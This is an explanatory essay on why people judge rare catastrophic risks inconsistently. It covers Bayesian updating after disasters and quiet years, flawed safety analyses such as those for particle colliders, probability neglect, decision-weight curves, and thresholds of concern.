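# Why people judge rare catastrophic risks inconsistently and revise their estimates slowly

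## Rare disasters and how an estimate of them should change

A rare catastrophic risk is a harm that is very unlikely in any given year but very severe if it happens. Examples include floods that destroy a house, reactor accidents, pandemics and asteroid strikes. Such events have a small probability, which here means roughly 1 in 100 or less over the period in question. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge these risks for more than half a century, and the judgements are hard to reconcile. A family on a flood plain may go without flood insurance yet worry about a terrorist attack or a trace of some chemical in the tap water, though either is far less likely than a flood to harm them.

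People underreact to some rare risks and overreact to others. Californians who went uninsured in flood and earthquake areas in the 1970s were ignoring yearly chances of perhaps 1 in 100 or even 1 in 50, according to *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 2010). *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes people who pay for protection against dangers that experts rate as extremely unlikely, out of a gut response to the mere existence of the risk. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) notes that some mental mechanisms push people toward action and others toward inaction. One of these mechanisms, judging an event by how easily examples come to mind, can push them either way.

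Behaviour of this kind could come from the probability a person states, the weight that probability gets in a choice (its decision weight, which can be larger or smaller than the probability itself), or the way the stated probability changes after a flood or after thirty years without one. An experiment that looks at one of these can easily miss the others. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* is named for a difference between estimates and choices. People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, but they tend to give those events too little weight when they choose from their own experience. When they choose from a description of a one-off gamble that states the chances, they tend to give the rare outcome too much weight. People make some choices without considering probability at all. In one experiment that Kunreuther and colleagues cite, only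 22% of the subjects asked for any information about probabilities before they judged a set of risky business decisions. So going without flood insurance doesn't show that a family thinks floods are impossible, because the family may have an accurate estimate and never use it.

### Expected loss, odds and Bayes' rule

Risks are usually measured by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $3,000 a year, as does a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $30 million. People who are averse to risking ruin may want to spend more than the expected loss on protection, and most buyers of insurance do. But expected loss alone explains why the difference between two tiny probabilities matters. If the harm is a billion deaths, an increase in probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 raises the expected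 loss from 100 deaths to 10,000.

To work out how an estimate should change, it helps to switch from probabilities to odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, joins the two:

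new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so the chance for an American picked at random was 0.87%, or about 1 in 115. This is the base rate, which is how often a kind of event happens when nothing is known about the particular case. Suppose we then learn that the person was 75 or older, as were 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who lived. Being that old was about 10 times as common among those who died, a figure called the likelihood ratio, and it raises the chance that this person died to 8.2%, or about 1 in 12.

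Evidence of the same strength moves the probability of a rare event by fewer percentage points than it would move an even chance. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes the odds to 10 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The expected loss rises tenfold, but the estimate only moves from 0.01% to 0.1%, and anyone who rounds to whole percentages will see no change. The same evidence would raise an estimate of 50% to 91%.

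Underreaction means changing an estimate by less than Bayes' rule requires, and overreaction means changing it by more. To show that people do either, one must first work out how much change the rule requires. For rare disasters, the required change is much larger after a disaster than after a year without one.

### One disaster against a hundred quiet years

Suppose a town has a chemical plant and nobody is sure how safe it is. One resident gives 90% credence to a yearly accident rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10% credence to a rate of 1 in 100. The resident's estimate for the coming year is the average of the two rates, each weighted by its credence:

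0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 917

More than nine-tenths of that number comes from the rate of 1 in 100, which the resident thinks is probably wrong.

Then the plant has an accident the next year, and the owners rebuild it exactly as it was. An accident is 100 times more probable under the rate of 1 in 100 than under the rate of 1 in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The odds on the higher rate rise from 1:9 to 100:9, which is a credence of about 92%, and the estimated chance of an accident the following year rises to about 1 in 109.

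A year without a disaster is much weaker evidence. It has a probability of 0.99 under the higher rate and 0.9999 under the lower one, a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which barely changes the estimate. A hundred such years in a row give a ratio of about 0.37, which lowers the credence in the higher rate from 10% to about 4% and the estimate to about 1 in 2,040.

| What the resident has seen | Credence in the rate of 1 in 100 | Estimate for the next year |
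|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 1 in 917 |
| One quiet year | 9.9% | 1 in 925 |
| Ten quiet years | 9.1% | 1 in 995 |
| A hundred quiet years | 3.9% | 1 in 2,040 |
| An accident in the first year | 92% | 1 in 109 |
| An accident, then ten quiet years | 91% | 1 in 110 |

One accident multiplies the estimate by more than eight, while a century without one only roughly halves it. It would take about 460 accident-free years to offset a single accident.

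A resident who keeps an estimate of 1 in 917 through a quiet decade has therefore made almost no mistake, but keeping it after the accident requires a good reason. The owners may have found the cause and removed it, or the resident may have had much stronger grounds for the low rate in the first place, such as records from thousands of similar plants. Someone who saw only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the rate was 1 in 100 would start at about 1 in 9,900 and move to about 1 in 5,050 after an accident. The estimate roughly doubles but stays very small. Kousky and colleagues likewise say that another event justifies little updating when a system is well understood and there is plenty of data on frequency.

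Some people wrongly lower their estimate of a disaster's likelihood after one occurs. Kunreuther and colleagues report that residents of flood plains commonly say they have had their "100 year flood" and so need not expect another for a while. A flood should leave the estimate for next year unchanged if the flood rate is fixed and known, and raise it if the rate is uncertain. Lowering the estimate would make sense only if one flood made another less likely.

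Using only two candidate rates simplifies the arithmetic, but real uncertainty covers a whole range of them. *Disasters with Unobservable Duration and Frequency* (Acharya, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) represents this uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard tool that summarizes a person's belief in two numbers. The belief is roughly equivalent to having seen the first number of disasters over the second number of years, so the estimated rate is the first divided by the second. Each disaster adds one to the first number, and each quiet year adds one to the second.

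Two people can give the same estimate of a disaster's yearly probability and see the same event, yet need to revise by very different amounts, because their estimates rest on different amounts of evidence. If one person's estimate of 1 in 100 rests on the equivalent of one disaster in 100 years, a new disaster should raise it to 1 in 50, and a hundred years without one should lower it to 1 in 200. If the other person's estimate of 1 in 100 rests on the equivalent of ten disasters in 1,000 years, a new disaster should raise it only to 1 in 91, and a hundred years without one should lower it only to 1 in 110. To tell whether either person revised too little, researchers need to know how much evidence was behind the original estimate, and surveys rarely measure this.

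Acharya and colleagues model an ideal learner who does not know the disaster rate. The longer a calm has lasted, the longer this learner expects it to continue. If the learner's belief rests on evidence equivalent to two observed disasters, an estimate of 1 in 100 a year implies an expected wait of 200 years rather than 100, because the true rate might be close to zero. The learner therefore spends less on prevention and insurance than someone who knew the rate. Once a disaster begins, uncertainty about how long it will last makes the same learner very cautious. From outside, this looks like ignoring danger in good times and exaggerating it in bad times, a pattern that behavioural economists usually attribute to bias. The model shows that this pattern alone is not enough to establish an error. But because the result comes from mathematics rather than observations of people, it leaves open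 how much real complacency is rational in this way.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the financial crisis of 2008. Veldkamp (2019), in *Beliefs, Tail Risk, and Secular Stagnation*, points out that ten years without another crisis do not undermine the lesson of the first, since they are consistent with a crisis that comes once in 50 years. (An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 50 has about an 82% chance of not happening in a given decade.) Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2020), in *The Tail That Wags the Economy*, built this into a model in which people estimate the risk of extreme shocks from data. In the model, one extreme event changes their beliefs permanently or nearly so, which could help explain why output stayed below its old trend for so long after the crisis.

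### Why the sum is hard to do in practice

Unlike the resident near the chemical plant, hardly anyone has two well-defined rates and a credence for each. Kousky and colleagues doubt that people, even those trained in decision analysis, use Bayes' rule in full in everyday life.

Few people hold a prior, the estimate from which the rule starts, because nobody can think through every possible disaster in advance. A car once came through the front wall of Carl Glatfelter Jr.'s house in Pennsylvania and pushed him out of a back window. Kousky and colleagues guess that he might have said 1 in 100 million if forced to name a yearly probability beforehand. Asking people after the event does not work, because they do not retain their old estimate. Most Americans had never contemplated an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, so their estimates of terrorism risk should have gone up after it. Yet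 in a survey of law students published in 2003, around 40% believed that their estimate had been higher before the attacks than at the time of the survey. In a second survey, of professional-school and business students, more than two-thirds believed this.

Remembering the old estimate accurately would not be enough either. As the gamma example shows, the right revision depends on how firmly a person held the estimate. They would have to recall how likely they had thought each of many possible rates was, for an event they had never considered. Kousky and colleagues call this almost beyond human capability.

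It is also often unclear how many trials there have been, which matters because a disaster in one trial is strong evidence of a high rate and a disaster in a million trials is not. Few people outside the intelligence services know how many terrorist plots failed last year, and possibly nobody knows how many people have come into contact with a given chemical.

Even for floods, which hydrologists record, two centuries of data are not enough to tell a fairly safe river from a dangerous one. The flood data for St. Louis go back to the early 1800s. But if a river has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood of a given size, it has about a 13% chance of no such floods in 200 years and about a 14% chance of four or more. Kousky and colleagues say an accurate estimate would require thousands of years of records, and the risk would change over that time. Engineering works on the Missouri and the Mississippi,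 building in the watershed and possibly climate change have already raised the flood risk around St. Louis. When the rate is changing, older years without a disaster should count for less, and a new disaster should shift the estimate more than it would if the rate were fixed.

People can also overestimate a risk that nobody was tracking until something went badly wrong, as Pratt and Zeckhauser (1982) showed in *Inferences from alarming events*. Suppose a large accident first draws attention to a class of machine after 1,000 machine-years of use. Accidents at least this large must happen less often than once in 1,000 machine-years, because a somewhat smaller accident would also have drawn attention, and the 1,000 machine-years are the wait for any accident large enough to notice. Pratt and Zeckhauser found that treating them as the wait for an accident at least this large can easily overstate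 the risk by a factor of 3. The resident near the chemical plant avoids this mistake by having started to count before the accident, which people who learn of a danger from the news cannot do.

Despite these difficulties, people still need to estimate the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, notes that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from the qualitative judgement of experts. They cannot put off the choice until they have better numbers, because doing nothing is one of the options.

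### When the analysis may be wrong

A technical report with a very small number in it seems to offer a way out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why it often does not. Suppose that a careful report puts the probability of some catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and the probability that a reader actually needs is

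P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. An estimate can also be wrong because the model or the underlying theory is wrong. In the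 Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of a gap in the theory, since nobody in his day knew of radioactive heating.

The main test case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated the risk that it would create "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet into more strange matter. Reasoning from the similar collisions that cosmic rays have produced for billions of years, they put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument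 would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. They repaired the argument, and the corrected bound on the risk was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year. The same problem weakens the evidence from the quiet century when a disaster would leave no witnesses, because any observer would see quiet years whatever the rate.

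When the reported risk is 1 in a billion, a flaw could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can be lower by at most 1 in a billion. This limits the force of the objection that a flaw might just as well mean a smaller risk. I think many physicists would raise a better objection, about the other invented number.

The weak point in the example is the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this number should be. If a report turns out to be worthless, its reader falls back on whatever estimate was reasonable without it. In the example, the report puts the risk at 1 in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the fallback estimate is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in a million. If the fallback estimate is 1 in a million, the total is about 1 in 500 million, only twice the report's own figure.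 The correction is therefore much larger for dangers that were plausible before anyone analysed them than for dangers for which nobody could name a mechanism.

Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, would have to be if the argument for its safety were flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed. They saw no argument for a number that low. They did praise the safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for its layers. Black holes from the collider should evaporate. If they do not, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that fails too, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars rule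 out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. Using independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are wrong, which adding another decimal place to one argument cannot do. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which adapts the argument from faulty analysis for use in the courts, reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, but no chain of human reasoning is nearly that reliable.

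One objection is that this argument proves too much, because nobody can show that dropping a pencil has no chance of ending the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, so the expected losses cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a related worry, that a big enough claimed disaster could forbid almost anything, however tiny its probability. It sets this worry aside for AI because the probabilities claimed there are far from tiny. The argument also applies to itself, since it too could be wrong, but this does little to weaken it. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% still brings the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

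In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost more than $500 million in a single day, in market conditions to which its historical model gave a negligible probability. Its founders later spoke of a "10-sigma event", which under a normal distribution has a probability below 1 in 10²². A faulty model is by far the likelier explanation than an event that rare. Yudkowsky (2008) describes the case in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, an early attempt to apply experimental research on errors of judgement to global catastrophe.

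Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, drew on a study in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were correct 90% of the time. Yudkowsky suggested that when an expert says "a million to one" without actuarial data or a well-tested model, the true figure is probably more like 20 to 1. This is a rough guess, since comparing the frequency of homicides and suicides is different from putting an upper limit on the risk from a particle collider. He did not apply it to odds that can be calculated reliably, such as the 1 in 100 million chance that a lottery ticket wins, because ticket sellers would go broke if those figures were unreliable.

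Yudkowsky had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, but by 2008 that statement seemed to him "complete gibberish". He also warned that people who know about biases may use that knowledge only against their opponents and end up changing their minds more slowly than before. Almost all the experiments he could cite dealt with smaller matters, such as floods, student deadlines and oil-soaked birds. There was not yet any experimental literature on how people judge the risk of human extinction, and he thought there should be.

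## Why one small probability looks much like another

A correct estimate of a tiny probability does little good if people react to it as they would to any other tiny probability. To test whether they do, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told laypeople how likely a serious accident at a chemical plant was, giving each person only one number. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that the average insurance premium people would pay did not differ between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, although the expected loss falls 100-fold over that range. Payments were also about the same for 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, another 100-fold range.

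Kunreuther and colleagues also offered comparisons with other risks, such as death in a car accident, to see whether people could then tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one. They found that a little context was not enough, and concluded that people need fairly rich information, especially comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale, so that they can draw on their own feelings about each one.

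One explanation relies on what the psychologist Christopher Hsee called evaluability. A feature that is hard to judge on its own has little influence on a decision, even when people care about it. People know that 35°C is hot because they have lived through thousands of days at other temperatures, but nobody has that kind of experience with a risk of 1 in a million. Sunstein writes that a risk of 7 in 100,000 and a risk of 4 in 100,000 both seem small. Most people who see both will prefer the lower risk, but they still won't know how much more it is worth.

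This also suggests why a single comparison helps so little. If driving is more dangerous than either of two plants, comparing them with driving shows only that both are safer than driving. Several scenarios spread along the risk scale can show that one plant is just below a familiar danger and the other far below it. But this is imperfect evidence that scenarios give people a better feel for the number. When the list is ordered by danger, people may rate one plant as safer just because it is lower on the list.

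### Decision weights for tiny probabilities

Economists usually describe a weak response to probability with a curve that turns each stated probability into a decision weight. One widely used curve comes from the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its decision weight, ln is the natural logarithm, and a is a number that researchers fit to people's choices between gambles. If a is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further a falls below 1, the flatter the curve of w(p) becomes over most of its range. For a probability of 1 in 100, −ln p is about 4.6. With a = 0.65, raising this to the power a gives about 2.7, so the weight is exp(−2.7), or about 0.067.

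| Stated probability | Decision weight (a = 0.65) | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.067 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.014 | 145 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0075 | 750 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0040 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0023 | 23,000 |

Between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the probability falls 10,000-fold, but the weight falls only about 17-fold. Every weight in the table is higher than its probability, and the ratio between them grows as the probability shrinks. So a person whose choices follow this curve exaggerates a tiny risk and responds too little when it becomes ten times smaller.

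Even this curve is not flat enough to account for the chemical-plant results. If payments followed the weights, someone who would pay $100 for insurance against a 1 in 100,000 risk would pay about $30 against a 1 in 10 million risk. If payments were proportional to probability, that person would pay $1. The people in the experiment paid as much to insure against the smaller risk as the larger one, so something besides the usual distortion of probabilities probably affected what they paid.

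The lower rows of the table are also extrapolations far below the probabilities researchers use to fit such curves. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, note that most laboratory studies of "rare" events use chances of 5% or more, and the smallest they found was around 1 in 200. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) notes that nobody has measured decision weights for probabilities below 1 in 100. It extends a different curve, by Gonzalez and Wu, down to 1 in a million. At that probability, the typical participant's curve gives a weight of 0.002 and the most extreme participant's gives 0.03, 15 times as much. A smooth curve also leaves out people who treat a tiny chance as zero, a common response according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

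### Two tiny risks side by side

Showing people two small probabilities together helps them tell the two apart, but less than one might hope. Sunstein collects several studies in which the same people valued risk reductions of different sizes. In a national survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues (1985), more than 40% of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death despite a large difference in the probability. A decade later, Jones-Lee's group found that people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries. In a study of hazardous waste by Smith and Desvousges, people would pay less as the stated reduction in the risk of death grew.

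Perfors and Van Dam asked whether people can represent differences between tiny probabilities. They gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and had them choose between a cautious gamble and a bold one. The bold gamble offered larger gains but carried a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of losing every point. When the cautious gamble carried no risk of loss, slightly more people chose it than the bold one. Other participants saw a cautious gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything and a bold gamble with 15 times that chance, and most of them chose the bold one.

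People did not treat a chance of around 1 in 1,000 as zero, since some gave up larger gains to avoid it. But when both gambles carried some risk, they seem to have ignored a 15-fold difference in risk and compared the gains. In a second experiment, with 485 new participants, the risks were about ten times larger and the bold gamble was clearly worse on average. A majority still chose it for a single play, though a smaller one than before. When people had to set a policy for 2,000 plays, those who chose the same gamble for every play split about evenly between the two, which suggests that the difference in risk had some influence.

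Perfors and Van Dam read this as a sign that people mostly do not encode differences between tiny probabilities. But the stakes were so low that participants had little reason to think about those differences. For someone with 5,000 points in the first experiment, the bold gamble's additional risk meant losing an average of 7 more points per play, worth less than a tenth of a cent. Choices also did not vary with the number of points people had to lose, but that is no reason to think they could not tell 3,000 from 7,000. Perfors and Van Dam suspect that the phrase "lose everything" drew attention away from the amounts. Most participants could surely have said, if asked directly, that 15 in 10,000 is more than 1 in 10,000.

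### When the outcome is frightening

People also ignore differences in probability that are impossible to miss. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people to imagine an experiment in which they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, or might have to pay a $20 penalty. They then asked how much people would pay to avoid taking part. Different groups saw different probabilities, and Sunstein gives the median payments:

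| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Payments to avoid the penalty rose 18-fold with the probability, while payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Sunstein attributes this to what he calls probability neglect, in which strong emotion fixes people's attention on the bad outcome and crowds out the question of how likely it is. Unfamiliar numbers cannot explain the difference, because everyone knows that 99% is close to certain and 1% is not. In other experiments he cites, people waited through a countdown to a possible shock, and their bodily arousal depended on how strong the shock would be but not on how likely it was. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) found a similar pattern in how people look for information. People looked up outcomes and probabilities equally often when they stood to lose money, but looked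 up outcomes more often than probabilities when the choice was about the side effects of medicines.

The payments might also cover both the worry and the shock. A person who would give $7 to avoid the worry and $3 to avoid the shock itself would pay $7.03 at 1% and $9.97 at 99%, almost exactly the medians in the table. Worry is unpleasant, so paying to avoid it is not obviously a mistake. But this explanation still involves neglect of probability, because it requires the worry to be the same at 1% as at 99%.

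Another explanation does not depend on emotion. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability (1% of $20 is 20 cents) but cannot do the same with a shock. They found that people are generally less sensitive to probability when the outcome is not money, and they saw Rottenstreich and Hsee's result as one case of this.

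To separate emotion from the difference between money and other things, the outcome has to stay the same while the description changes. Sunstein did this with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked them for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some of them read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful", and others read no description. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a repeat at Harvard. The average payments were as follows:

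| Students and description | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7-fold |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8-fold |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1-fold |
| Harvard, gruesome | $211 | $250 | 1.2-fold |

In all four rows, payments rose much less than the tenfold increase in risk, and the gruesome description weakened the response at both universities. But the evidence for the description's effect is weak. The difference between descriptions at Chicago was not statistically significant, and the Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each. The students also had to choose from a list of amounts that jumped from $0 to $25, so a student who would have paid $10 to remove the smaller risk could not say so. All of them were paying to eliminate a risk, and people pay extra for certainty, which would have raised the payments for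 both risks and narrowed the ratio between them.

Anger may have an even larger effect than fear. Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998) compared radiation from nuclear waste, which outrages people, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People responded to a nuclear-waste risk of 1 in 100,000 just as they did to one of 1 in a million. The difference in outrage between the two sources affected people's responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When people could compare the risk with normal levels, the effect of outrage was still equivalent to about a 2,000-fold difference. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that people may simply want compensation for the outrage, in an amount that depends little on the probability.

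### Later tests of emotion and format

FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists only one replication of Rottenstreich and Hsee, which failed. In *Many Labs 2*, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested the prediction that people prefer an emotionally attractive prize more when it is uncertain than when it is certain. They found a very small effect in the opposite direction. This weakens the general theory that emotion flattens the response to probability, but the study did not test the shock payments. Zeckhauser and Sunstein did run a revised version of the shock experiment, and again found no significant difference between payments to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and payments to avoid a certain one.

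Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, showed 85 students identical graphs of how risk rises with exposure, labelled as either lung cancer from smoking or car crashes from speeding. The students rated cancer as riskier, and their ratings for it rose less between the low and the high risk level. Since both dangers are hard to express in money, this is some evidence for the emotional explanation over the one by McGraw and colleagues. But the rating scale stopped at "maximal risk possible", so ratings that were already high had less room to rise.

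In a second study, with 100 people, Heard and Rakow presented the figures in a graph, a table or a single sentence. The gap between cancer and car crashes was clear for people who read the sentence, but not statistically significant for those who saw the table or the graph. The difference between the three formats was not significant either, so this is only a hint that format can offset emotion. There was better evidence that format affects how well people's ratings reflect the numbers. The figures included one line on which risk climbed steeply and one on which it climbed slowly, and people's ratings reflected this when they had the graph or the table, but not when they had one sentence at a time. The table worked about as well as the graph. Seeing several numbers at once seems to help, as the idea of evaluability predicts.

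Adding a picture of the danger did not help in the most recent of these experiments. *Visualizing in the Mind's Eye* (2026) asked 400 Americans to imagine a 1%, 5% or 9% chance that a wildfire would do $80,000 of damage to their home over the next 30 years. They saw the probability as text or as a grid of 100 icons, which were either plain grey squares or orange burning houses. The format made no significant difference to what people would pay to remove the risk, and the burning houses brought fewer images to mind than the squares did.

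Existing concern about wildfires made more difference. Participants paid about $750 more for each additional point of concern on a ten-point scale, after allowing for the stated probability. That amounts to a difference of about $6,800 between the lowest and highest levels of concern. By comparison, the expected loss rises by $6,400 between a 1% and a 9% chance of fire. The worried participants may have been reacting to fear, but they may also have doubted that the stated chance was right for a home like theirs.

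### Other reasons for paying the same

In the chemical-plant experiment, a probability seen on its own had little influence on how much people paid to avoid the risk. This does not establish that people cannot tell the three risks apart, because each person saw only one probability and the researchers compared averages between groups. The participants might all have ranked the risks correctly if they had seen them together. Outside the laboratory, however, people usually encounter risks one at a time, as they did in the experiment.

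A tight budget could also lead people to pay the same amount to remove different risks. Suppose someone thinks it is worth $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and $100 is all they can spare. They will also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance, though they would pay $1,000 if they had it. But they should pay only $10 to remove a 1 in a million chance and $1 for 1 in 10 million, which they can afford. The budget would limit them even at 1 in 10 million only if removing a 1 in 100,000 chance were worth at least $10,000 to them. Limited money therefore explains equal payments well only for the larger risks in a range.

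Distrust of the stated number is a more serious problem for very small risks. Ord and colleagues' argument that a risk analysis may itself be flawed applies to a plant's safety report as much as to a particle collider's. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the report is badly wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident if it is. This adds about 1 in 100,000 to whatever risk the report states. Stated risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million then become about 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000. The 100-fold difference shrinks to a factor of about two, so a reader who would pay nearly the same to avoid either risk is being consistent.

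The same distrust would have much less effect on the larger risks that Kunreuther and colleagues used. If a reader added 1 in 100,000 to both 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000, the two would still differ by a factor of about 60. To bring them within a factor of two, the reader would have to add roughly 1 in 660 to every stated figure, which would mean almost entirely disbelieving the report. So distrust could explain the equal payments between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, but difficulty in judging the numbers better explains those between 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000. The benefit of richer comparisons also supports this explanation, because hearing about car accidents doesn't give people more money or more reason to trust the plant's owners.

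Many of these experiments used imaginary money, but the problem persists when the stakes are large and real. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with substantial sums and very small probabilities. When the researchers left the probability of loss ambiguous and raised it 1,000-fold, payments hardly changed. They depended much more on how worried people were than on how likely they thought the loss was. Ambiguity gives people a reason to fall back on their own guesses, but a 1,000-fold change should still have affected what they paid.

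Market prices and wages may reflect differences between small risks that most people overlook. Sunstein notes that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious harm and that riskier jobs tend to pay more, though he found no clear data on whether wages differ between jobs with a risk of 4 in 100,000 and those with a risk of 7 in 100,000. A minority of buyers and workers who notice such differences may be enough, because their choices change prices and wages for everyone else.

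## Why some people ignore a small risk and others exaggerate it

Prelec's curve gives every tiny probability too much weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced decision weights in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. They wrote that people have trouble grasping extreme probabilities and so either ignore a very unlikely event or give it too much weight. This makes behaviour near zero hard to predict, and they did not expect one smooth curve to work all the way down to zero. *Rediscovering Risk*, which applies the theory to consumers, also treats behaviour in this range as unpredictable.

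Many people ignore extremely unlikely losses, but the usual probability-weighting curves imply the opposite, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) showed in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $100, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of losing $1 million all have an expected loss of $1. Someone who multiplied each loss by its weight on Prelec's curve, with a = 0.65, would pay up to about $7, $145 and $4,000 respectively to avoid them. Insurers would then find cover against the rarest disasters the easiest to sell, even at prices far above the expected loss. Because many people instead ignore such losses, al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed a curve that gives extremely small probabilities almost no weight. But no single curve can explain why one person pays nothing to avoid a risk and another pays several times the expected loss.

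### The threshold of concern

One explanation is that people treat a risk as zero when its probability falls below their threshold of concern, and that this threshold varies from person to person. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 50 would pay nothing to avoid a 1 in 100 chance of a loss, while someone with a threshold of 1 in 500 would notice the same chance and might then give it too much weight.

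Early evidence that people ignore risks below some threshold of probability came from *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977), in which people imagined drawing one ball from each of several urns. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. In another, 250 balls in 1,000 were blue, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. Every urn had an expected loss of 1 point, and the premium for full insurance was always 1 point. More people insured against the frequent small losses than against the rare large ones, although people who dislike risk should care most about insuring against the loss of 1,000 points.

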